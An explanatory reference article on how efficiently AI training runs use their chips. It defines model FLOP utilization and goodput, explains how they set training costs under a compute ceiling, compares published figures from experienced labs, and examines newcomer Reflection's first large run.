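# Hardware utilization in large AI training runs: experienced and first-time teams compared

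## What sets the price of a fixed amount of training computation?

Training a large AI model means repeating one calculation many thousands of times on a large group of specialised chips, usually for weeks, and the chips are billed by the hour. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), whose makers advertise a top speed that no training run reaches. How close a run gets depends on the model, the hardware and the team, so two teams that rent identical sets of chips for a month can complete very different amounts of training.

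Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A compute ceiling is a legal or agreed limit on the FLOP a developer may use to train one model. Developers that train up to the same ceiling buy the same amount of computation, so a newcomer whose chips do half as much useful work per hour pays about twice as much for it.

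### A training step on many chips

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training step starts with a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the model to predict each next token. In the backward pass, they calculate how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error in those predictions. An optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

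Large models do not fit into one chip's memory, so engineers split the work, usually in several ways at once. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) timed the training of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Groups of eight GPUs shared the matrices inside each layer (tensor parallelism), and 35 such groups each held a different slice of the layers (pipeline parallelism). Eight copies of this 280-GPU arrangement worked on different parts of the batch (data parallelism). Each step took 39 seconds, and at the end of it the eight copies had to combine their results before updating any parameters.

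No GPU can run ahead of the others, so one slow chip or machine, called a straggler, makes the rest wait, and one failed chip can stop the job. Such a job also cannot start until every chip it needs is free at the same time, according to *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), Google's account of its own chip fleet.

### Peak throughput, MFU and goodput

A chip's peak throughput is the maximum FLOP/s it could theoretically reach in a given number format. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) calculates 989 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic by multiplying its 132 processor blocks by 4,096 FLOP per block per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second.

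Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the operations a model mathematically needs per second of training, divided by the peak throughput of the chips in use. Google popularised it in its 2022 paper on a language model named PaLM. The original definition, as NVIDIA (2026) explains it in a December blog post, compared the tokens per second a run processes with the tokens per second it would process if every chip ran at peak. Written out:

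MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Even very good software cannot reach 100% utilization. NVIDIA cites a 2021 measurement on BERT, an older language model, in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. The remaining time went to small operations that add almost nothing to measured utilization.

Before PaLM, most reports gave hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which counts every operation the chips execute. To save memory, engineers often have the chips discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. HFU counts this recomputation in full, although it adds nothing to the model's training. Korthikanti and colleagues found that recomputing everything added 30 to 40% to the running time. When they removed nearly all of the recomputation from the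 530-billion-parameter model, MFU rose from 42.1% to 54.2%.

MFU describes a job while it is running, and large jobs do not run all the time. Goodput is the share of a run's clock time that yields lasting training progress. The AI developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), calculates it by dividing the time spent on steps that survive into the final model by the run's total duration. The numerator excludes the time it takes to notice a failure, find replacement machines and reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). It also excludes the time spent on any work after that checkpoint, which must be redone.

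Other organisations define goodput differently. Google multiplies three "goodputs": how much of the fleet's time goes to jobs that have all their chips at once, how much of that time produces progress saved in a checkpoint, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. The third is nearly the same as MFU, so Google's combined figure is closer to what this reference calls delivered utilization. That is MFU times goodput, or the share of peak throughput over the whole run that contributes to the finished model.

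Goodput and MFU must be defined consistently, or their product will miss some of the loss. After each restart, Reflection's job took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. The steps completed during that time contribute to the final model, so the company counts the time as good and includes the slowdown in MFU. Its MFU was 21% in steady running and 18% with the restarts averaged in. Multiplying goodput by the 21% figure therefore leaves out the slowdown after restarts.

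### From utilization to a bill

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a chip's theoretical output per hour is its peak times 3,600. Multiplying by MFU gives what the chip produces for the model while the job runs, and multiplying by goodput gives what the team gets to keep. Divide the FLOP the team wants by that hourly yield and the answer is a number of GPU-hours, each being one chip used or reserved for one hour. Then multiply by the price:

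cost = FLOP / (peak × MFU × goodput × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An H100 at 40% MFU performs 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, before any failures. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP would take roughly 700,000 GPU-hours at that rate, or about 880,000 at 80% goodput. Halving MFU to 20% doubles the latter figure to 1.76 million. Halving goodput to 40% instead has the same effect, because the hours needed, and therefore the cost, are inversely proportional to the product of MFU and goodput.

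Moderate shortfalls in MFU and goodput also compound. A team with 40% MFU and 90% goodput gets 36% of peak, while a team with 30% MFU and 70% goodput gets 21% and so pays 71% more for the same model.

The formula covers only the chips used in the run, so it leaves out spare GPUs, trial runs and salaries. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as warm spares, which ran lower-priority work. A team that rented whole racks and had no other work for the spares would pay an eighth more per GPU-hour of training.

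### Estimating the FLOP

The numerator needs an estimate of its own, and there is a simple one. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it from a single matrix multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size, one to find out how the error depends on the parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before. That makes another 4. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

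training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues were already using this estimate at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), takes the same approach. Both papers also leave out the attention operation, in which the model compares tokens with one another. Attention typically accounted for under 10% of the total computation in GPT-3 and related models.

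A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its training computation should be calculated from the active parameters. Reflection's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining computation was therefore about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate this 21-fold.

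Beam can also be used to test the cost formula, because Reflection published every input except the price. With a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, an MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77%, the formula predicts 2.98 million GPU-hours. The pretraining run occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.23 million GPU-hours. The prediction is about 8% low, which seems reasonable for a calculation that combines several rounded, published figures. Working backwards, an outsider who knows a run's parameters, tokens, chips and duration can calculate delivered utilization directly (about 13% here) without relying on a reported MFU.

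### Why two MFU figures seldom compare

Reported values of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) are not fully reliable, because teams roughly agree on the definition but calculate the numerator and denominator differently.

MFU depends on which peak speed is used as the denominator, and chips have higher peaks when they calculate with shorter numbers. *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell*, a slide deck by Luca Wehrstedt of Meta, lists peaks for the H100's generation of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, includes a log from an 8-bit training run at about 407 trillion FLOP/s that gives the MFU as 41%. That figure is correct only if the denominator is the 16-bit peak, and using the 8-bit peak lowers it to 21%.

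A team training in a low-precision format can honestly calculate MFU from either that format's peak or the 16-bit peak, but the label should show which one it used. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which trains in 4-bit numbers, labels its figure "BF16 MFU" after the 16-bit format in the denominator, and explains that it measures training speed, not how much of the 4-bit circuits' capacity is used. During one 6,144-GPU run that Pedersen and colleagues monitored, engineers switched from a mixture of formats to 16-bit alone for debugging. MFU rose even though the chips' throughput stayed about the same, because the theoretical peak was lower.

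Specification sheets can also mislead by giving peak speeds for sparse matrices, which have a pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, so *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* has to halve the published sparse figure for NVIDIA's newer GB200 to get its peak. Dividing by the sparse figure would halve the MFU. Even careful sources give somewhat different peaks for chips in the GB200's generation, Blackwell. Reflection uses 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for its variant, *Format-Aware Fusion* uses 2,500 for the GB200, and Wehrstedt's slides have 2,568.

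The main disagreement about the numerator is how to count attention. The computation attention requires grows with the length of the text and is not included in the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate. According to the textbook chapter, the ratio of attention to the other matrix multiplications is the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width, so for a model about 8,000 numbers wide, the two are equal at around 64,000 tokens. Reflection leaves attention out, having found that it came to about 2% in pretraining. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, counts it in full. *CWM* (2025) and *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) count roughly half, because a language model needs to compare each token only with earlier ones, which makes half of the comparisons unnecessary.

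The way attention is counted can change a run's reported MFU by several percentage points. The model in *Format-Aware Fusion* needs 57.9 billion FLOP per token at a text length of 8,192 tokens, and the formula's terms imply that 12.9 billion of those are attention, counted in full. If a run of this model scored 40% MFU on that count, the same run would score 36% with half the attention counted and 31% with none. In benchmarks of attention alone, counting it in full instead of half doubles the reported speed. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes a benchmark program whose full count produced speeds above the GPU's physical peak, which makes the mistake easy to spot.

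MFU excludes recomputation by definition, but some reported figures include it anyway. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video-generation model whose reported MFU was 26%. After engineers added the recomputed work to the FLOP count, the figure rose to 33%, in line with the hardware readings. By PaLM's definition, 26% was the correct MFU, and 33% is an HFU.

### A busy GPU may be doing very little

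A typical GPU dashboard shows a different kind of utilization, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel (a program running on the chip) was executing. One small kernel is enough to count, even if the rest of the chip is idle. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, include a screen showing a GPU at 100% utilization with its tensor cores, the circuits built for matrix multiplication, at zero.

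*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that the busy percentage can stay high while MFU falls when chips spend their time fetching data from memory. A first-time team watching the busy percentage could believe for weeks that it was using nearly all the computation it paid for. The share of time the tensor cores are active is much more informative. The cloud provider CoreWeave, in *Measuring MFU and job performance*, treats it as an upper bound on MFU for training that depends on those cores.

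### Checking MFU against the hardware

Pedersen and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, turned that idea into a systematic check. To estimate the share of peak throughput in use, they multiplied the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the ratio of the chip's actual clock speed to its maximum. This requires no knowledge of the model, so errors in a FLOP formula can't affect the estimate. They compared it with software-reported MFU on 608 production training jobs, which 26 users ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025.

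The counters and the software agreed almost perfectly on average, at 25.0% and 25.1%, but they often differed on individual jobs, and the correlation across all 608 jobs was 0.53. The study's headline correlation of 0.78 excludes 82 jobs whose FLOP counts turned out to be wrong. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether the counters work, but 0.53 is more relevant to how far to trust an MFU reported by someone else's software.

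Both errors were in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used training software. The larger one involved a mixture-of-experts model that compressed its data before passing it to the experts. Megatron-LM's formula assumed full-size data and overcounted the computation about threefold. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but the counters gave 25.58% and the corrected MFU was 18.45%, below the average. In the second case, the formula treated every layer of a mixed architecture as standard and gave 24.51%, while the counters gave 15.56%. After a fix, the reported figures for later runs of a similar design were within a percentage point of the counter readings.

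This ought to worry a newcomer more than an old hand, since a new team is likely to start from a public framework and take the MFU it prints at face value. There is some comfort in the sizes. On jobs with 768 GPUs or more, the range that matters for large runs, the average disagreement stayed under five percentage points. (At an MFU of 15%, five points is still a third of the bill.)

The counters are also biased, in this case upward, because they register everything the tensor cores do, including recomputation and the padding that the chips add when a matrix does not divide evenly into blocks. In controlled tests on single multiplications, padding alone typically made the reading one or two points too high. The counters therefore measure something closer to HFU than to MFU, and they overstate the efficiency of a team that recomputes everything.

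NVIDIA's December 2026 post presents the measure for general use under the name Tensor Flop Utilization. It reports an average of 17.2% for general language-model training across its fleet measurements, and a correlation of 0.98 between the measure and software MFU. That correlation comes from 174 jobs in a single pretraining effort on 6,144 GPUs, with each job's readings averaged first. The moment-by-moment correlation in the underlying study was 0.72. The post and the study share most of their authors and data, so the 0.98 is not independent confirmation.

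Still, even a rough reading can be useful. A robotics group training on 256 H100s noticed that its counter-based figure was lower than expected, and traced the cause to a debugging option that someone had left on in the shared code. The option made the chips wait for extra checks on every exchange of data, and turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold.

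## What utilization do experienced teams reach?

An experienced team here means an organisation that has completed several training runs on roughly a thousand chips or more, using its own training software. Few such teams publish their MFU. Those that do have mostly reported 40 to 55% for dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts (sparse) models, published figures range from about 28 to 44%.

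### The dense-model record

The PaLM paper, which popularised MFU in 2022, also provided the first benchmark for other teams. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a book-length guide, lists the 540-billion-parameter model's MFU as 46% on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. The guide's rule of thumb for training is to aim for more than 40%.

Other teams had passed PaLM's utilization by 2023. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) compares dense models of 65 to 76 billion parameters and reports 49.4% utilization for Meta's original LLaMA and 53.3% for MosaicML's MPT-70B. The paper's own setup reached 59.6%, but it used only 64 GPUs, and its large vocabulary inflates the figure somewhat.

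High utilization is much harder to maintain on thousands of chips. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes the training software of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The software ran a 175-billion-parameter model at 55.2% MFU on 12,288 NVIDIA A100-generation GPUs, compared with 41.2% for NVIDIA's public Megatron-LM software in the same setup.

The team also measured what each change contributed in a smaller test on 256 GPUs, starting from an MFU of 47.7% with Megatron-LM. Running the two halves of each layer in parallel instead of in sequence raised MFU to 52.3%. Limiting each token's attention to a window of nearby tokens added another percentage point. Three changes that let the chips exchange data while calculating brought it to 59.5%. Faster versions of small operations raised it to 61.2%, and other fixes, such as better data loading, to 62.3%. A different optimizer then let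 the team triple the batch size, which brought MFU to 65.3%.

The parallel layers, the attention window and the new optimizer, which change the model or how it learns, accounted for 8.6 points of that 17.6-point gain. Such changes can make a model worse, so ByteDance first tested them on a 13-billion-parameter model, training it on more than 100 billion tokens for the first two and about 250 billion for the optimizer. A first-time team can copy these changes but has to trust that the results carry over to its own model.

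Running on more GPUs reversed much of the gain. With the batch held at 768 text sequences, MFU fell from 65.3% on 256 GPUs to 59.0% on 1,024, because each GPU had less work to do between exchanges of data. With a batch eight times as large, it fell from 59.1% on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2% on 12,288. These benchmark results leave out time lost to restarts. ByteDance also used the software for a production run of several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs, which restarted over 100 times.

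Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 is the best-known dense run on H100s. Meta reported an MFU of 41% on about 16,000 GPUs, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). MFU dropped to 38% when Meta extended the model to texts of 131,072 tokens, because 16 machines had to share each text and exchange parts of it.

Much smaller H100 runs do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% utilization on 128 H100s in a run that took about five days. It also compares its speed with the fastest matrix multiplication measured on an H100, 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 80% of the specified peak. The run reached 70% of that measured speed, while Meta's 41% utilization works out to a little over half of it.

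### Better software on unchanged chips

Benchmarks by Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, help show how much an MFU figure depends on when the run took place. The benchmarks used NVIDIA's test scripts and ran on NVIDIA's own H100 cluster, so the results show the utilization that the chip's maker can reach.

In January 2024, about a year after the H100 went into mass deployment, NVIDIA's software reached 34% MFU when training a GPT-3-sized model (175 billion parameters) on 128 of the GPUs. By December, the same test reached 54% on the same hardware because NVIDIA's engineers had written faster code for calculating on the chips and for moving data between them. MFU for 8-bit training rose less, from 29.5% to 39.5%, measured against the chips' higher 8-bit peak. At SemiAnalysis's assumed cost of $1.42 per GPU-hour, the 8-bit gain cut the cost of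 training on 300 billion tokens from $218,000 to $162,000.

Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 in July 2024, so it trained the model before most of this improvement. Patel and Nishball later found an MFU of around 54% for the same model using 16-bit numbers, on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s. Meta used seven times as many GPUs as the largest of these clusters, so it is hard to tell how much of the 13-point gap comes from scale and how much from newer software. Either way, a team that starts today with current public software has an advantage that Meta's engineers lacked.

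Llama 3's 8-bit training was about 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit run, although its utilization was lower, at about 43%. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so 43% of it is about 850 trillion FLOP/s.

Adding GPUs lowered utilization only slightly in these tests when the batch grew with the cluster. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, going from 64 to about 2,000 H100s lowered the 16-bit MFU from 54.5% to 53.7%, and the 8-bit MFU from 38.1% to 35.5%. The choice of cloud provider mattered more. On one of Google Cloud's older H100 services, SemiAnalysis had found MFU 10% below average for a model of that size and 15 to 20% below average for a sparse model.

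Teams have to repeat this process on new hardware. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack in which fast copper links join 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GPUs. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that no one, including the most advanced laboratories, had completed a large training run on it. The copper links kept failing even after long burn-in tests, and operators complained that the tools for finding the faults were poor. SemiAnalysis put the cost of owning a GB200 at about 1.6 times that of an H100, so it has to do at least 1.6 times as much useful work to be worth buying.

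That assessment is now out of date in one respect, because Reflection has since trained Beam on 6,144 Blackwell-generation GPUs in racks of the same size. The new racks easily meet the standard for speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, finds that they process about three times as many tokens per second per GPU as H100s. Benchmarks of this kind do not count downtime, which reduces that advantage.

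### Sparse models

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published unusually full figures for its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company gives an MFU of 43.7% on 2,048 H800s when it counts attention in full and 38.9% when it counts only the half that the model needs. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with US export rules.)

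Both figures use the 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit numbers. Against the 8-bit peak, the same speeds come to 22% and 19%. The company also reports processing 272.8 billion tokens per day. The simple estimate of 6 × active parameters × tokens converts that to 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is lower because the estimate leaves out attention. Someone could therefore defensibly report this run's utilization as 44%, 39%, 35%, 22% or 19%.

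ByteDance's sparse models reach lower utilization than its dense ones. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 352-billion-parameter model reached an MFU of 32.5% on 240 H800 GPUs and 27.9% on 1,440 with the batch size fixed. Megatron-LM trained the same model at about half the speed on the larger cluster, which implies an MFU near 15%. ByteDance has also used MegaScale-MoE for a run of several months on more than 10,000 GPUs, but the MFU figures come from the smaller tests.

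Huawei reached a similar level on its own Ascend chips. Its *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) report describes a 718-billion-parameter model that began at 18.9% MFU on about 4,000 chips and ended at 30.0% on about 6,000. Before training it, Huawei simulated around 10,000 possible designs to find one that suited the hardware. The company later applied the same software improvements to a smaller model, and *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that these raised its MFU by a relative 35%.

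Two more sources report speeds in FLOP/s, which can be divided by the chip's peak to get MFU. NVIDIA's Megatron Core report gives speeds for DeepSeek-V3 and another open model, Qwen3-235B, on both H100s and GB200s. The GB200's 16-bit peak is about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, as noted earlier. Its 8-bit peak is twice that, which is consistent with the 10,000 trillion that *LatentMoE* (2026) gives for 4-bit numbers. The second source, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its best result for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters was 858 trillion FLOP/s per GPU on 512 B300s, another Blackwell-generation chip.

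The speeds from NVIDIA and Ai2 are probably higher than either would see in real training. In a sparse model, a small component called the router decides which sub-networks (experts) process each token. A real router sends more tokens to some experts than to others, so the GPUs holding the busier experts fall behind. NVIDIA forced its router to spread tokens evenly, and Ai2 assigned them at random, so neither test includes much of this delay.

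The table below compares the figures. An asterisk marks a value calculated from a published speed or converted from one peak to the other.

| Model and setting | Type | Chips | MFU, 16-bit peak | MFU, 8-bit peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, training run | Dense | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | – | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* |
| ByteDance 175B, test | Dense | 12,288 A100 generation | 55.2% | – | Jiang and colleagues |
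| Llama 3 405B, training run | Dense | about 16,000 H100 | 41% | – | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, 16-bit test | Dense | 2,304 H100 | 54% | – | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, 8-bit test | Dense | 2,304 H100 | 86%* | 43% | Patel and Nishball |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's own cluster | Sparse | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% | 19–22%* | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
| ByteDance 352B, test | Sparse | 1,440 H800 | 27.9% | – | Jin and colleagues |
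| Pangu Ultra MoE, training run | Sparse | about 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% (format unclear) | – | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| Qwen3-235B, 16-bit test | Sparse | 256 H100 | 32%* | – | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Qwen3-235B, 16-bit test | Sparse | 256 GB200 | 30%* | – | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit test | Sparse | 1,024 H100 | 37%* | 19%* | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
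| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit test | Sparse | 256 GB200 | 42%* | 21%* | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Ai2 1.2T, 8-bit test | Sparse | 512 B300 | 38%* | 19%* | Tao and colleagues |

### What the leading laboratories keep to themselves

The table has no current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published an MFU for any of their flagship models, and Google's best-known figure is still PaLM's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GPT-4 alongside PaLM, but its GPT-4 number is an outsider's estimate, so it is not included above.

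DeepSeek also discloses less than it used to. The infrastructure and pretraining chapters of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the larger model's size (1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active) and its training data (33 trillion tokens), which imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The chapters do not give an MFU, the number of chips or the total GPU-hours, so outsiders cannot calculate how efficiently DeepSeek used its hardware.

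The published figures may be a poor guide to what the best teams reach. Companies have more reason to publish a high MFU than a low one, which would bias the figures upward. But the most experienced laboratories are mostly missing from the record, and they might do better than any team listed.

### Why sparse models score lower

A dense model uses the same large matrices for every token, which is the kind of work GPUs do best. A sparse model splits much of that work among its experts, often hundreds of them, and each expert processes only a small share of the tokens. The matrix multiplications are therefore smaller and use less of the chip. NVIDIA's engineers found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

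All the experts also have to be in memory, so engineers spread them over many GPUs. Every sparse layer then has to send its tokens to the right GPUs and collect the results. In an internal ByteDance model, this and other communication took up 32% of training time. NVIDIA puts the figure for DeepSeek-V3 at up to 60% if engineers do nothing to reduce it.

Good software can hide this delay by having the chip calculate while data is in transit, as long as the calculation takes longer than the transfer. Jin and colleagues derive a simple ratio for the experts:

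calculation time / transfer time ≈ 1.5 × expert width × link bandwidth / peak FLOP/s

Expert width is the inner dimension of each expert's matrices. The transfer can overlap completely with the calculation only if the ratio is above 1. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of experts or GPUs, so a developer can add experts without lowering it, but making each expert narrower does lower it. The experts in ByteDance's test model are 14,336 numbers wide. Those in DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 3,072 wide, which would cut the ratio by almost 80% on identical hardware.

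A faster chip also lowers the ratio unless its links improve at the same pace. From the A100 to the H800, peak throughput rose from 312 to 989 trillion FLOP/s while link bandwidth fell from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, so the ratio dropped nearly fivefold. Memory bandwidth also lagged behind throughput, rising only from 2.0 to 3.4 terabytes per second. Jin and colleagues trained the same sparse model on several kinds of GPU and found that MFU was lower on the more powerful chips.

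A rough calculation shows why this lowers MFU more for sparse models. Suppose a new chip multiplies matrices twice as fast and does everything else at the old speed. A dense model that spends 70% of its time on matrix multiplication would finish a step in 65% of the original time, and its MFU would fall by 23%. A sparse model that spends 50% of its time on matrix multiplication would take 75% of the original time, and its MFU would fall by a third.

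In practice the newest chips have done better than this. Qwen3-235B ran at 32% of the 16-bit peak on H100s and 30% on GB200s, and DeepSeek-V3 used slightly more of the 8-bit peak on GB200s than on H100s. The main reason is that 64 GPUs in a single GB200 rack can hold all of DeepSeek-V3's experts and communicate over fast copper links, while on H100s NVIDIA had to spread the experts over eight machines with slow links between them. The bottleneck then became the CPUs that issue instructions to the GPUs.

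### A fair yardstick for a newcomer

An MFU of about 20% is normal for a well-tuned sparse model on new chips only when measured against the 8-bit peak. In a fairly direct comparison by NVIDIA, using 8-bit numbers on H100s, the dense Llama 3 405B reached 43% of peak and the sparse DeepSeek-V3 reached 19%. The fall from roughly 40% to roughly 20% therefore appears without any change of chip, and comes from sparsity and from dividing by the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high as the peak Meta used for its 41%.

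Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the only sparse run in these sources with utilization near 20% of a 16-bit peak. Reflection is a newcomer, so its result cannot be the standard for judging newcomers. NVIDIA's fleet average of 17.2% is also a poor standard, because it mixes carefully tuned jobs with neglected ones.

Training in 4-bit numbers will make reported utilization look even lower. NVIDIA pretrained its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) model mostly in a 4-bit format. On NVIDIA's GB300 chip, the 4-bit peak is three times the 8-bit peak, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), so a run at 21% of the 8-bit peak would be at 7% of the 4-bit peak at the same speed.

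Some low figures also reflect a deliberate choice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares sparse models trained on 64 GPUs. One model, with fewer active parameters, learned more per FLOP for most of the run, but it used the hardware less efficiently and lost its lead once MFU was factored in. A developer paying by the hour might reject that design, but might well choose it and accept the lower MFU under a compute ceiling, which limits FLOP rather than hours.

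For a newcomer training a sparse model, the fairest comparison is probably 30 to 40% of the 16-bit peak, with real runs nearer the bottom of that range than benchmarks. A team at 20% would need 1.5 to 2 times as many GPU-hours as an experienced one, before counting any losses to failures. Against ByteDance's 55% for a dense model, the ratio would be almost 2.8, but much of that difference would be unrelated to experience.

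## What happened in new teams' first large runs?

New teams have low utilization and also lose time to failures, but few publish enough for an outsider to work out the combined loss. Reflection has published the fullest account. It released Beam, its first open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), in November 2026. The Swiss public project Apertus and the Korean company Upstage have also described their difficulties in useful detail.

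### A restart every five hours

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs over 21.9 days. The company was new to runs of this size, but earlier runs had taught its engineers to expect frequent interruptions. They built their training software from Megatron-LM. Before launch, they ran the final configuration on fewer GPUs and compared its speed, memory use and error with their predictions. The company then froze the code and kept engineers on call in shifts. Any machine coming back from repair had to pass a stress test of at least two hours.

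Even so, the job needed 103 recoveries, or about one every five hours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step. Detecting the failure, shutting down the job and finding machines took 5.5 of those minutes, and starting the training program took the other 4.2. The chips then sped up gradually, reaching 95% of their normal speed after a median of 50 minutes. Reflection calls this delay the "MFU climb", and in 19 cases the job crashed again before it was over.

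These delays account for only a small part of the lost goodput. At the median of 9.7 minutes, 103 recoveries would take about 17 hours, but at 77% goodput the run lost between four and a half and five days. Since the climb counts against MFU rather than goodput, most of the lost time must have gone to repeating steps done since the last checkpoint and to outages far longer than the median.

Some of the failures could cause long outages. Power problems shut down the entire fleet several times. When a network card failed, the job often hung instead of stopping, because a bug in NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs hid the error. The chips then sat idle until a timer in PyTorch ended the job. Reflection used a workaround until NVIDIA fixed the bug in the library's next version.

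Other failures came from Reflection's own systems or its suppliers'. Login credentials expired mid-run and crashed the job. Engineers had a fix, but it missed the code freeze, so they had to add it during the run. The shared storage slowed down or became unreachable several times, twice because of network changes outside Reflection's control. GPU memory and switches inside the racks also failed.

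With 20% of the training steps left, Reflection stopped the job and relaunched it with all the fixes it had accumulated. Engineers had adjusted the alarm thresholds and checkpoint frequency and improved the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

The fixes probably caused most of the improvement, but the last stretch lasted only 3.4 days, so luck may have contributed. A single power failure across the fleet would have lowered goodput noticeably. Reflection's goodput was also lower in midtraining, the next stage, which used more specialised data and longer texts. It was 81.3% over 69 hours with texts of 32,000 tokens and 86.1% over 25 hours with texts of 512,000 tokens. Both figures were still higher than the early run's 73.2%.

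In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Meta's much more experienced team reports 95 to 97% effective training time for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If that term means roughly what Reflection means by goodput, Meta lost 3 to 5% of its time with five times as many chips as Reflection, which lost 23% over its whole run and 8% at the end.

### What the interruptions added to Beam's bill

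Multiplying Beam's average MFU of 18% by its goodput of 77% gives a delivered utilization of about 14%, slightly above the 13% calculated earlier from the model's FLOP and the chips' time.

The difference might be rounding, but there is a more likely explanation. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, which left 20.2 days for the run. If the company calculated goodput over those 20.2 days, the two methods agree almost exactly, since 0.18 × 0.77 × 20.2 / 21.9 is 12.8%. (This is an inference from the arithmetic. Reflection's own table puts the 77% next to the full duration and describes it as including these events.)

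The 14% figure, which leaves out the 1.7 days, is the fairer measure of how well Reflection trained Beam, because a team that puts its chips to other good use has not wasted them. For outsiders estimating a model's training computation from the calendar, 13% is more useful because they usually can't see such interruptions.

Judging by Beam's own best performance, interruptions made the run cost about 1.4 times what it would have otherwise. The job ran at 21% MFU when it had no restarts to recover from, and goodput was 92.3% with the fixes in place, which together give a delivered utilization of 19%. Compared with running at that level throughout, low goodput raised the cost by a factor of 1.20 and slow recovery after restarts raised it by a factor of 1.17.

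That comparison slightly overstates the late run's efficiency, because that part of the run presumably had some restarts and slow climbs too. As a rough check, if every step processed the same number of tokens, the last fifth of the run performed 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 3.4 days, or about 16% of peak. The whole run then used only about 1.2 times the GPU-hours it would have needed at that final pace. The excess was between 0.5 and 0.85 million GPU-hours out of roughly 3 million.

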